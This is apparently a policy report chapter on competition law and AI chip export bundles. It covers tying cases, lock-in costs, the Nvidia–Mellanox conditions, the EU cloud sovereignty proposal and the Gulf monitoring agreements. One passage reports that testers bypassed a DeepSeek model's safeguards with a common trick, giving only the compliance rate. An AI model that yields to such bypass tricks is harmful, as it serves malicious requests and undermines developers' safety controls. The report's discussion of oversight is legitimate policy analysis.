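| The customer may not alter the machine or add accessories | Only approved firmware and software |
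| Only Tetra Pak may maintain and repair the machine | Administrator accounts that only the vendor holds |

The European Commission fined Tetra Pak 75 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro) in 1991 for these and other practices. Tetra Pak argued that it had to protect public health and its own reputation, since a bad carton could make people ill. The courts answered that the company could have published the technical specifications for cartons, and that ordinary liability law covered any harm.

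These decisions apply to dominant companies and do not outlaw inspections or resale limits in general. Tetra Pak's clauses helped it enforce an unlawful tie. A clause would be much easier to defend if an export licence required it and it set no condition about whose model the customer ran. A vendor can also enforce rules on its own service without a tie.

An AI vendor that wanted to tie its chips to a particular model would have to explain why a specification was not enough. Under a specification, it could sell chips to any cloud company that verified its customers, kept agreed logs and passed an independent audit, whichever model that company ran. This would achieve most of what a safety-minded government could want from the hardware.

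The vendor's best reply is that a safe model is harder to specify than a safe carton. IBM could test a card electrically, but nobody can reliably test whether a rival's model will refuse a dangerous request under every kind of pressure, or whether its safeguards will survive fine-tuning. That argument has some force, but it also applies to the vendor's own model. The vendor would have to show that its product was safer, and a court might reasonably ask why public authorities should not do the testing.

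Jerrold's defence might work for a while, because exporters have little experience of supervising AI systems abroad. A vendor that relied on it would be wise to announce an end date and describe the tests that rival products could pass to be allowed in earlier. But Jerrold was protecting itself and its buyers from equipment that did not work, whereas a misused AI system often works exactly as its buyer intended and harms other people. After Hilti, a European court would probably leave that problem to governments.

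### Machines that customers could only rent

A company keeps the most control over a machine by leasing it instead of selling it. United Shoe Machinery, which supplied most American shoe factories in the early twentieth century, leased its main machines. According to a 1914 House report, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in Hyde's case, a manufacturer who installed a single rival machine could lose all of United's, which would "wreck the business". The leases were a kind of remote disablement by contract, and Congress passed the Clayton Act that year partly to prevent this.

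The Supreme Court upheld an order against United's tying clauses in 1922, but the company went on leasing. In 1953 a federal judge in Massachusetts found that its ten-year leases, together with its refusal to sell, had helped it keep its monopoly. He ordered United to offer the machines for sale and to shorten its leases. IBM, which had normally leased its equipment, accepted a similar remedy three years later. The *IBM 1956 Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1956) required it to sell the equipment as well.

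Under both remedies, customers could still rent machines, but they could also buy them, which allowed independent repairers and second-hand sellers to compete with the manufacturer. A second-hand market makes export control harder, because it is also how chips reach people who are not supposed to have them. In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia told investors that it has no physical control of its products after sale and must rely partly on its customers' and partners' compliance programmes. It could solve that problem by renting out all its chips, but a competition authority might see this as a dominant supplier eliminating the market in used ones.

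Selling access to a model only through the cloud is less likely to cause antitrust problems. Several developers compete at the frontier, and customers who want a copy can download an open-weight model. In the United Shoe and IBM cases, customers had few alternatives.

### Changing the terms after the sale

Customers can also become trapped by equipment they own. Kodak sold photocopiers and microfilm equipment in competition with several other makers. Independent companies offered to service Kodak's machines, often more cheaply than Kodak did. In the mid-1980s, Kodak began restricting these companies' supply of spare parts. Eighteen of the companies sued, alleging that Kodak had tied its repair service to its parts.

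Kodak replied that it could not have market power over repairs, because customers would buy another company's copier if it overcharged them. In *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Supreme Court voted six to three not to accept this argument without a trial. New customers might go elsewhere, but existing ones had already paid for expensive machines, and many could not have worked out the lifetime cost of repairs before buying. Kodak might therefore gain more from overcharging existing customers than it lost in new sales. A jury later found against the company.

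Lower courts have generally read the decision narrowly. They are more sympathetic to customers whose vendor changed its policy after the purchase than to those who knew the terms from the start. An AI vendor that states in the first contract what it will monitor, what it will charge and when it may suspend service is therefore in a stronger position than one that adds these terms once the customer's hospitals and ministries depend on the system.

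Broadcom's purchase of VMware in 2023 is a recent example of such a change. VMware's software lets many separate workloads share one server, and large companies build their data centres around it. Broadcom stopped selling permanent licences and combined thousands of products into a few subscription bundles. AT&T, which had bought permanent licences years before, sued in 2024 to keep its support. AT&T said Broadcom had proposed to raise its annual bill by 1,050%. The companies settled that November without a court deciding who was right.

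### What is lock-in worth?

A locked-in customer will put up with a higher price until leaving becomes cheaper. Suppose that a government has built its services on one vendor's AI stack, and that moving to another would cost $300 million in new equipment, rewritten software, retraining and disruption. The vendor raises its price above a rival's for the next five years. At a discount rate of 10%, which reflects the fact that money paid later costs the government less today, the most it can add each year is

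$300 million × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) = about $79 million.

Payments of $79 million at the end of each year for five years are worth $300 million today. If the payments would be larger than that, the government gains by leaving. The result depends on how long the higher price would last.

| Cost of leaving | Annual overcharge over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $60 million | $40 million | $24 million |
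| $300 million | $121 million | $79 million | $49 million |
| $600 million | $241 million | $158 million | $98 million |

These are upper limits, and a vendor that wants a good reputation with other governments will probably stay well below them. Chips also wear out and lose value, so the cost of leaving falls sharply when the buyer has to replace them anyway. The vendor has the most power just after the buyer finishes installing a system.

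A vendor that could overcharge a locked-in customer by $79 million a year could instead demand audits and reports that cost the customer that much. Lock-in therefore makes safety rules easier to enforce, but the vendor could also use it to enforce any other demand.

Buyers who expect this can ask for compensation in advance. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, in their 2007 survey of the economics of switching costs, describe "bargains-then-ripoffs", in which sellers compete fiercely for new customers and then overcharge them. In the example, competing vendors might offer up to $300 million in discounts to win the contract. The customer may then pay no more in total than it would have without lock-in. But the price will often rise after the minister who announced the discount has left office.

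A customer can also make leaving cheaper. If the government kept a third of its work on a rival's system, and this cut the cost of moving from $300 million to $200 million, the largest overcharge would fall from $79 million to $53 million a year. Regulation can help somewhat. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, cloud contracts must let customers start leaving on no more than two months' notice, and from 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for switching. If switching fees made up $30 million of the $300 million, abolishing them would lower the largest overcharge only to $71 million a year, because most of the cost comes from the customer's own software and staff.

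### Does a tie raise the vendor's profits?

Economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that a monopolist usually can't increase its profits by extending its monopoly to a second product. Suppose a customer will pay at most $100 million for a working AI system, and several equally good models are available for $20 million. A company with a monopoly of chips can charge up to $80 million for them. If it insists that the customer also buy its own model for $50 million, the customer will pay only $50 million for the chips, and the total is still $100 million.

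If this is right, companies must have other reasons for tying. They might do it to save on installation and support, to prevent faults that customers would blame on them, or to measure use. Evans and other advocates of the rule of reason conclude that courts should be slow to condemn a tie, because most ties help customers or do them little harm.

Michael Whinston showed in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990) that the argument can fail if the tied product has large fixed costs, as AI models do. Imagine a rival developer that spends $1 billion a year on training and earns $5 million a year from each customer, so it needs 200 customers to survive. Of the 300 customers in the market, 180 can't do without the monopolist's chips. If the monopolist supplies chips only with its own model, the rival can reach at most 120 customers and has to close. With the rival gone, the monopolist can charge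 those 120 customers more for its model, even though they never needed its chips.

In Whinston's basic analysis, the Chicago result that a monopolist gains nothing by tying still holds if every buyer of the tied product also needs the monopolised one. AI models don't fit that exception well, because developers can adapt a model to run on several makes of chip. Whether a tie would drive out developers depends on how many customers are free to choose other chips.

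Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, went further in *Tying, Bundled Discounts, and the Death of the Single Monopoly Profit Theory* (2009), arguing that the theory holds only under narrow assumptions, including that all buyers use the two products in the same proportion. IBM's customers plainly did not, and neither do buyers of AI, since one may run its chips day and night while another uses them for a few hours. A tie that charges each buyer according to use can then increase profits without driving any competitor out of business. Elhauge would keep a rule close to the per se test but let sellers prove that a tie saves money or improves the product.

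Elhauge and his critics disagree mainly about metering. It can lower the price for light users, some of whom could not otherwise afford the product, but it charges heavy users more. Elhauge thinks that buyers as a group usually lose. Whoever is right, a vendor that says it bundles for safety may still have a commercial motive. Officials could test for one by asking whether the vendor would accept a flat fee, regardless of use.

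### Recent cases on cloud and AI bundles

In September 2025 the European Commission closed a case about Microsoft supplying Teams, its meeting and messaging program, with its Office software. Microsoft promised to sell Office packages without Teams at a lower price and to make it easier for rival programs to work with them. Most of the promises last seven years, and those on compatibility and moving data last ten. Microsoft can still sell the bundle to customers who want it.

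Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation of cloud computing in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, and that technical obstacles and fees for moving data discouraged customers from switching. It also found that Microsoft's licence terms made some of its software more expensive to run on rivals' clouds. An exporter could use similar pricing to push customers towards its whole stack while still selling each part separately.

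Authorities have also begun to examine AI features added to existing products. In July 2025 Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether Meta had abused a dominant position by adding its AI assistant to WhatsApp. In October Australia's regulator sued Microsoft under consumer law after the company added its Copilot assistant to home subscriptions and raised the price of one plan by 45%. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them clearly about a cheaper plan without Copilot. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

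All these cases involve office software or consumer apps, and none of the companies said it had to bundle to supervise customers. But the Teams settlement suggests that a European regulator would probably tolerate a bundle of AI systems as long as customers could also buy the parts at a fair discount, which a compulsory export bundle would not allow.

### Which country's law applies to an export?

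American competition law offers little help to a foreign customer. The passage of the Clayton Act that the U.S. Supreme Court applied to IBM covers only goods, not cloud services, and only those for use "within the United States". The broader Sherman Act reaches foreign trade, but Congress limited it in 1982, so it applies to exports only if the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on the American market, on imports into it, or on the business of an American exporter. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), the Supreme Court held that foreign buyers can't sue over harm they suffered abroad if that harm was independent of any effect in the United States.

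A Malaysian company forced to take an unwanted model with its chips would therefore have a weak case in an American court. An American model developer that lost its Malaysian customers because of the tie would have a stronger one, since the law protects American exporters from anticompetitive conduct by other American exporters.

Companies that want to export together can also ask the Commerce Department for a certificate under the Export Trading Company Act of 1982. The certificate protects them from criminal prosecution and triple damages for the conduct it describes. Commerce can't grant one if the plan would substantially reduce competition inside the United States or restrain the exports of a competitor, so a consortium that set out to exclude other American suppliers would probably not qualify.

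The importing country can apply its own law to sales on its territory. The EU, for example, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for abusing a dominant position, wherever the company is based. A vendor could comply by selling the products separately in Europe and bundling them elsewhere, but a government that wanted the bundle as a means of control would then lack that control over unbundled sales in Europe.

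How regulators define a market may also affect export controls. Nvidia told investors that the French competition authority was questioning whether gaming and data-centre GPUs are separate product categories, and warned that the answer might affect how the controls apply to gaming products sold in France and Europe.

A tying case would be more complicated if the exporting government ordered the bundle, which American export law does not currently do. The vendor would tell foreign regulators that it had no choice. Two Chinese makers of vitamin C successfully used this defence in the United States. In 2013 a jury found them liable for fixing export prices, and the damages came to $147 million. But in 2021 an appeals court in New York dismissed the case out of respect for Chinese law, which it found had required the companies to fix prices.

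European law has a similar defence for companies whose government leaves them no room to compete. But European courts developed it mainly for the laws of EU countries and might not extend it to an American export order. The defence would be even weaker if officials had only encouraged the company, because it could have declined.

### China's conditions on Nvidia and Mellanox

An importing country can forbid a bundle of AI hardware in advance, as China did when Nvidia bought Mellanox in 2020. Nvidia paid about $7 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment allows thousands of chips to work together, and needed approval from China's State Administration for Market Regulation. According to Akin Gump, the regulator estimated that Nvidia had 95 to 100% of the Chinese market for GPU accelerators, and Mellanox 80 to 85% of the market for one kind of networking equipment.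 The regulator feared that the combined company would make customers buy both products.

The regulator approved the purchase on seven conditions. It kept two of them secret, which the law firm had never seen it do before. In the five public ones, Nvidia undertook to:

- sell its accelerators and Mellanox's equipment without tying them together
- supply customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and let them stockpile up to a year's worth of products
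- keep its products compatible with other suppliers'
- keep some of Mellanox's communication software open source
- protect rivals' confidential information, partly by keeping the accelerator and networking teams apart

Akin Gump thought the regulator wanted the terms on stockpiling and open-source software partly as insurance against tighter American export controls. These terms would also weaken most kinds of vendor control. A customer with a year of spare parts can keep operating for a while after a cut-off, and one with the source code can maintain the software itself. Separate teams could make it harder for the vendor to compare records from different layers of the stack.

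The ban on tying covers an important part of Nvidia's business, data-centre networking. Networking revenue was $14.8 billion in the quarter to April 2026, three times as much as a year earlier and about a fifth of Nvidia's total data-centre revenue.

In December 2024, China began investigating whether Nvidia had kept its promises. On 15 September 2025, it announced a preliminary finding that the company had broken both the antimonopoly law and the terms of the approval. Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025) reported that the regulator would investigate further. Nvidia says the finding concerns its compliance with American export controls. These legally required it to offer weaker chips in China than elsewhere, which the regulator considered unfair discrimination against Chinese customers.

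Politics probably influenced the timing. Chan (2025), in *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*, noted that the announcement came during trade talks between the two countries. The case also fits a wider trend. Slaughter and May's *蛇年回顾* (2026), a review of Chinese competition law in 2025, found that China's merger conditions now concentrate on continuity of supply and market access, and that investigations involving foreign companies have become more prominent. Other importers with large markets could set similar conditions when an AI vendor next needs their approval for an acquisition.

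The regulator had not announced its final findings by 3 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US for China's Mellanox*. Nvidia has been able to ask for the removal of the conditions since April, but they remain in force until the regulator agrees. The newspaper also reported that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, claimed Nvidia had agreed not to move certain critical technology to the United States in return for approval of the purchase. He did not say which technology or whether the promise still held, and Nvidia declined to comment.

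For now the conditions have less effect than they once did, because export controls and Chinese policy have largely shut Nvidia out of China's market for data-centre chips. If that market reopened and the US government allowed Nvidia to sell chips there only as part of complete, supervised systems, Nvidia would have to either break the ban on tying and face a Chinese penalty or make no sales.

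## Would importing countries accept the bundle, and on what terms?

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have already accepted something close to the bundle, agreeing to outside supervision in return for advanced American chips. The European Union, by contrast, is drafting rules that would keep foreign-controlled clouds out of its most sensitive public services, and China summoned Nvidia over a suspicion that a chip could be controlled remotely.

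### What a buyer risks

A vendor that keeps logs for safety reasons holds records that its own government can demand, and more monitoring creates more of these records. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant can obtain data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened.

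A buyer can also lose the service without doing anything wrong. On 12 June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend two of its most capable models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers the same day. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to take a public frontier model offline. By July Anthropic had begun to restore access for vetted users, and the order was in litigation.

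Alvarez & Marsal conclude that computing on the customer's own premises is safer than access through a cloud. This is sensible advice for buyers but a problem for exporters, because each time a vendor cuts off access, customers want the forms of delivery that give the vendor least control. The Pentagon distrusted its dependence on Anthropic even though both are American, and a foreign defence ministry has at least as much reason to worry.

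Foreign law can also restrict whom a buyer employs. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, expected American licences for chips in the Gulf to prohibit Chinese technology and Chinese personnel. A local company would then have to turn away people its own country's law allows it to employ.

### China and the H20

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia designed for Chinese customers. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could be used to track their users or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor.

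The regulator may have had other motives. The United States had lifted a ban on H20 sales weeks before, and China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. In September the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. So the episode is weak evidence about how a country without a chip industry would behave. It does show how easily a government can use even a proposed control against the vendor, since Congress had not passed any tracking requirement when the regulator complained.

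CSIS warns that built-in controls would help rival suppliers in countries such as France, Germany and Israel, because those suppliers could present themselves as more neutral. The warning is more plausible for cloud services and models than for chips, because no company in those countries could replace Nvidia at scale. CSIS also points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the F-35 partly because of American control over its software. Rising costs were another reason, so it is hard to tell how much American control mattered.

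### Europe's four levels

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law on cloud computing and AI. According to its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers hold about 15%. The Commission worries about foreign laws that compel access to data and foreign decisions that could interrupt a service. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch" (Brussels Signal, *EU moves to lock US tech giants out of sensitive cloud market*, 2026).

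The proposal would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out what each would require:

1. The provider keeps its infrastructure and its customers' data in the EU.
2. The staff who run the service are in the EU too. A foreign-controlled provider must also prevent foreign access to customers' data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls.
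3. The provider is under European ownership and control, unless the Commission has approved the owner's home country.
4. The provider is under European control without exception, and has effective control over all its software.

An American export bundle would struggle to qualify even at level 2, because its purpose is to apply American trade controls to foreign customers. American companies might still qualify by letting a European partner run their software. In France, for example, Orange and Capgemini have set up a company, Bleu, to run Microsoft's cloud. In such an arrangement, the American vendor supplies the updates while the European partner controls the administrator accounts and logs.

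The exception at level 3 seems out of reach for the United States at present. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* says the foreign government must have no power to make the provider interrupt its service, and must not stop it from supplying cutting-edge technology. The order to Anthropic did both, nine days after the Commission published its proposal. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* says the suspension made the sovereignty agenda more prominent than any official document could have.

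The rules would leave American companies plenty of business. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a critical study from a European think tank, puts about 70% of public-sector activity at level 1, which American cloud providers can meet. The sovereignty test also leaves out hardware, so a European-run data centre could use Nvidia chips at any level. Its operator might well accept location checks on the chips but refuse to let an American company run the data centre.

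The act was still a proposal on 18 November, when the European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) recorded complaints from mostly non-EU companies and groups that it was discriminatory. European businesses still rent American cloud services, and so accept considerable vendor control. Europe mainly resists relying on these services for hospitals, police forces and armies.

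### The Gulf agreements

The Gulf states wanted more advanced chips than they could get without American approval, and could afford them. The conditions they accepted are the closest existing equivalent to a trial of the bundle. The table includes a Saudi university, KAUST, and an American scheme for approving data centres in advance.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who checks | Penalty | Public record of compliance |
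|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement (2024) | Security, export compliance and customers' identities, on the cloud that Microsoft runs | A joint committee of the two companies, due to meet quarterly | Financial penalties, with arbitration in London | No results, and the text is secret |
| G42's Regulated Technology Environment | Location of the chips, access to them and logs of activity | G42, with guidance from both governments | None announced | No audit results |
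| US approvals for G42 and Humain (2025) | Security and reporting requirements, not spelled out | BIS | None announced beyond ordinary export law | No results |
| KAUST's Shaheen III supercomputer | End use, data and trained models, under the export licence | The university and a consultant approved by Commerce | None announced beyond ordinary export law | The consultant's own account |
| Validated end-user scheme for data centres (2024) | Security and use of the data centre | The operator reports, and US officials can audit and inspect | Loss of validated status | No Gulf operator had joined by October 2025 |

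Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's leading AI company, in April 2024. Microsoft (2024) announced a "binding agreement" with G42, drawn up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. The text remains secret, but Chavez, who once led Microsoft's US public policy work, pieced together the main terms from public reports. G42 must check its customers' identities to exclude Chinese entities. Microsoft has also considered a "vault within a vault" that would isolate the chips and model weights from the rest of the building. Microsoft can seek damages through arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts.

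The agreement has two serious weaknesses. First, it appears to cover only the cloud that Microsoft operates in G42's data centres, not G42's other projects. Second, Microsoft is G42's supplier and shareholder and has a seat on its board, so half of the committee that looks for violations represents a company that would lose money if the committee found a serious one.

G42's own system covers chips that G42 runs itself. In a press release distributed by Medianet (2025), the company said its Regulated Technology Environment would govern the chips that the United States had just approved. G42 describes screened staff, continuous logging, and physical and electronic barriers around the regulated machines. It also plans to verify the chips' location and track their use cryptographically, but it has not explained in detail how the tracking would work. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state,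 said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. But G42 would be monitoring itself, and the evidence would be stronger if the chips sent signed reports directly to BIS.

The approvals date from 19 November 2025, according to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, may each buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says only that the companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS will monitor them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publishing these requirements. Other countries could then see what they would have to do to get the same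 chips, and outsiders could judge whether the terms were strict.

An exporter might divide control with the importing country, as in a much larger preliminary agreement from 2025. The United States would reportedly let up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year go to the UAE. Chavez reports that about 100,000 of them would go to G42, for the UAE to run itself, and the other 400,000 to American companies operating there. Humain has also accepted both arrangements. Amazon will run the cloud in one Humain project, and Humain will run a separate network of data centres with Nvidia's chips.

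KAUST, the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, has the only known independent monitor. The university adapted a research committee that had existed since 2009 to screen projects for its Shaheen III supercomputer, whose newest section ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026. Alvarez & Marsal presents KAUST as proof that supervision need not hold back performance. The firm discloses that Commerce approved it as KAUST's monitor, and some of its consultants also helped design G42's environment while at a previous firm. The supercomputer's speed ranking is not evidence that the monitor would catch misuse.

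Few countries could easily copy these arrangements. Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a large new programme would take one to three years to set up full supervision, which would cost a single-digit percentage of the programme's total, or $10 million to $90 million for a $1 billion system. They expect qualified staff to be harder to find than the money.

BIS had offered a more standard arrangement in 2024. A data-centre operator that passed a review would gain validated status and could receive chips under standing rules, if it accepted audits, inspections and reporting duties. Chavez suggests that the Gulf states may have preferred tailor-made deals or found the requirements too demanding. Validated status has also proved less secure than it sounds. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China, which held it under an older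 version of the scheme. BIS called the arrangement a loophole and did not accuse either company of breaking the terms.

Supervision may also weaken as these projects grow. Chavez describes an operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips and then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. Each step looks minor, and no official reviews the much larger system that results. Gulf investors also help fund American AI companies, so those companies might lobby against a US attempt to punish a Gulf customer.

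### What else could a buyer choose?

A customer that finds American terms too intrusive can turn to Huawei, the main alternative supplier of a whole system. According to Alvarez & Marsal, Huawei's cloud business began offering AI models as a service in April 2026 in nine more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Singapore and Brazil.

It might not get many chips. By September 2025 Huawei had installed about 300 of its Atlas 900 A3 systems, which hold up to 384 AI chips each, or roughly 115,000 in all. Chavez cites a report from early 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip ran finished models at about 60% of the speed of Nvidia's H100. On that basis, all those systems together would do the work of

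115,000 × 0.6 = 69,000 H100s.

A GB300 has roughly two and a half times the raw speed of an H100, so the 35,000 that G42 is allowed to buy match the raw speed of about 87,000 H100s. That single American approval covers more computing power than Huawei had installed in these systems for all its customers. The comparison is rough, and the figures are more than a year old. Huawei has since announced a system of 500,000 chips for late 2026. But Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China.

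Buyers also face American pressure to avoid Huawei chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system built on Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. Choosing Huawei would not free a buyer from foreign law either, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

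Models are much easier to replace than chips. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American ones, though they may be less safe. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The centre has an interest in promoting American AI, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Weak safeguards may even attract buyers that want fewer restrictions.

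Many buyers will therefore want to combine American chips with a Chinese model, as the UAE already has. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. An exporter that sold chips only with an American model would rule out a combination that even a close partner chose.

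### Strict terms or more customers?

Stricter terms catch more violations among the buyers who accept them, but fewer buyers accept. Suppose that 60% of buyers would take a strict bundle that detects 80% of violations, and that 90% would take a looser one that detects 50%. If all buyers are equally likely to break the rules, the strict bundle detects

60% × 80% = 48% of all violations,

and the looser one

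90% × 50% = 45%.

The strict bundle performs slightly better. But buyers who plan to break the rules are the most likely to refuse close supervision. If only 30% of them accepted the strict bundle and 80% accepted the looser one, the strict bundle would detect 24% of violations and the looser one 40%.

This still leaves out what happens to the buyers who refuse. If they can't find a good substitute, the exporter has prevented their violations without detecting them. The table assumes that half of the would-be violators who refuse give up because they can't find one.

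| | Strict bundle | Looser bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be violators who accept | 30% | 80% |
| Violations detected | 24% | 40% |
| Violations prevented because the buyer has no substitute | 35% | 10% |
| Total detected or prevented | 59% | 50% |

The strict bundle again does better, as it does with these numbers whenever more than 32% of the refusers have no adequate substitute. An exporter should therefore set the strictest terms on what customers can't get elsewhere, which at present means large numbers of advanced chips. Strict terms on a model for routine office work would mostly send customers to an open-weight model.

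The example counts every violation equally, although one military programme could matter more than a thousand minor breaches. It also leaves out honest buyers who refuse the bundle. They lose a useful product, and the exporter loses sales and some of its influence over how they use AI.

### Terms that divide control

An exporter could win over some reluctant buyers by sharing control with them, but most ways of sharing control reduce what the exporter can see or how fast it can act.

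An independent monitor, like the one CSET wants for location checks, is probably the easiest arrangement to agree on, because the buyer doesn't have to open its records to a foreign supplier. However, the vendor would see less of the system directly, and an outside monitor would usually notice problems later than a company watching its own machines. A monitor chosen and paid by the buyer would also have a reason to be lenient, so the two governments could appoint it jointly and pay it from a fund the buyer contributes to.

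Many importers would want a say in any shutdown. If both governments have to approve a stop order, the importing government can veto it even when one of its own agencies is the offender. If the system instead runs on an expiring licence that both governments must renew, either can stop it by refusing to sign. A compromise would let the exporter act alone to block future shipments and cut off the vendor's own model, but require both governments to agree before chips already in use could be stopped. In an emergency, the exporter might be able to suspend those chips for two weeks, after which a tribunal accepted by both governments would have to confirm the decision. The exporter would give up the power to disable a state customer's chips for longer than that on its own.

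Publishing the grounds for a shutdown would reassure buyers who fear losing their hospitals' computing in a trade dispute. The grounds would have to be precise enough for an inspector to check. The exporter could then not act against misuse that nobody had foreseen, and a careful offender could stay just below any numerical limit.

Notice and a right of appeal protect customers from mistakes, but they also give an offender time. Suppose that an operator with 35,000 GB300s receives 30 days' notice and uses them all for training at 40% of their theoretical speed. It could perform

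35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million = 9 × 10²⁵ operations,

or nine times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It could also copy its weights to another country. The agreement could reduce this danger by letting the vendor halt large training runs at once while hospitals and other essential services continued during the appeal.

Many governments would also want their data to stay in the country. Alvarez & Marsal acknowledge that checking end use by reading inputs and outputs conflicts with European privacy law and Gulf data rules, and that the alternative, inferring use from measurements of the workload, is only partly developed. The vendor could run its misuse filters inside the country and send only alerts abroad, but this would make it harder to uncover reseller networks by linking suspicious accounts in different countries. Local storage alone would not keep the data from American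 authorities, because the CLOUD Act's reach depends on who controls the data, not where it is stored. To prevent that access, the customer would have to hold the encryption keys, which could leave the vendor unable to read the records.

Keeping logs in the importing country is also dangerous if its government persecutes critics, because the local police could demand the records of prompts and users that the exporter wanted for safety. An exporter that cares about this might insist that the vendor delete most logs quickly, but that would also delete evidence of slow or repeated misuse.

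Exit rights would let a customer leave with its data and any models it had trained, making it easier to switch vendors and to resist the current vendor's demands. After the customer left, the vendor would no longer see how it used those models. The vendor could still track the hardware if the contract required the customer to return the chips, sell them back, or keep accepting location checks.

A vendor can't promise most of this alone, because its government can override the contract, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June, so the exporting government would have to sign too. Chavez suggests turning the validated data-centre scheme into a joint one, in which close allies help set and enforce the security standards. The United States would then have to consult them before changing the rules, which would sometimes slow it down, but it might gain more customers. Alvarez & Marsal consider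 consistent policy the most important condition for investment, and warn that partners may choose inferior technology if its supplier is more predictable. Even a signed agreement might not survive a change of president, so a cautious importing government would probably keep its most essential services on machines that nobody abroad can switch off.
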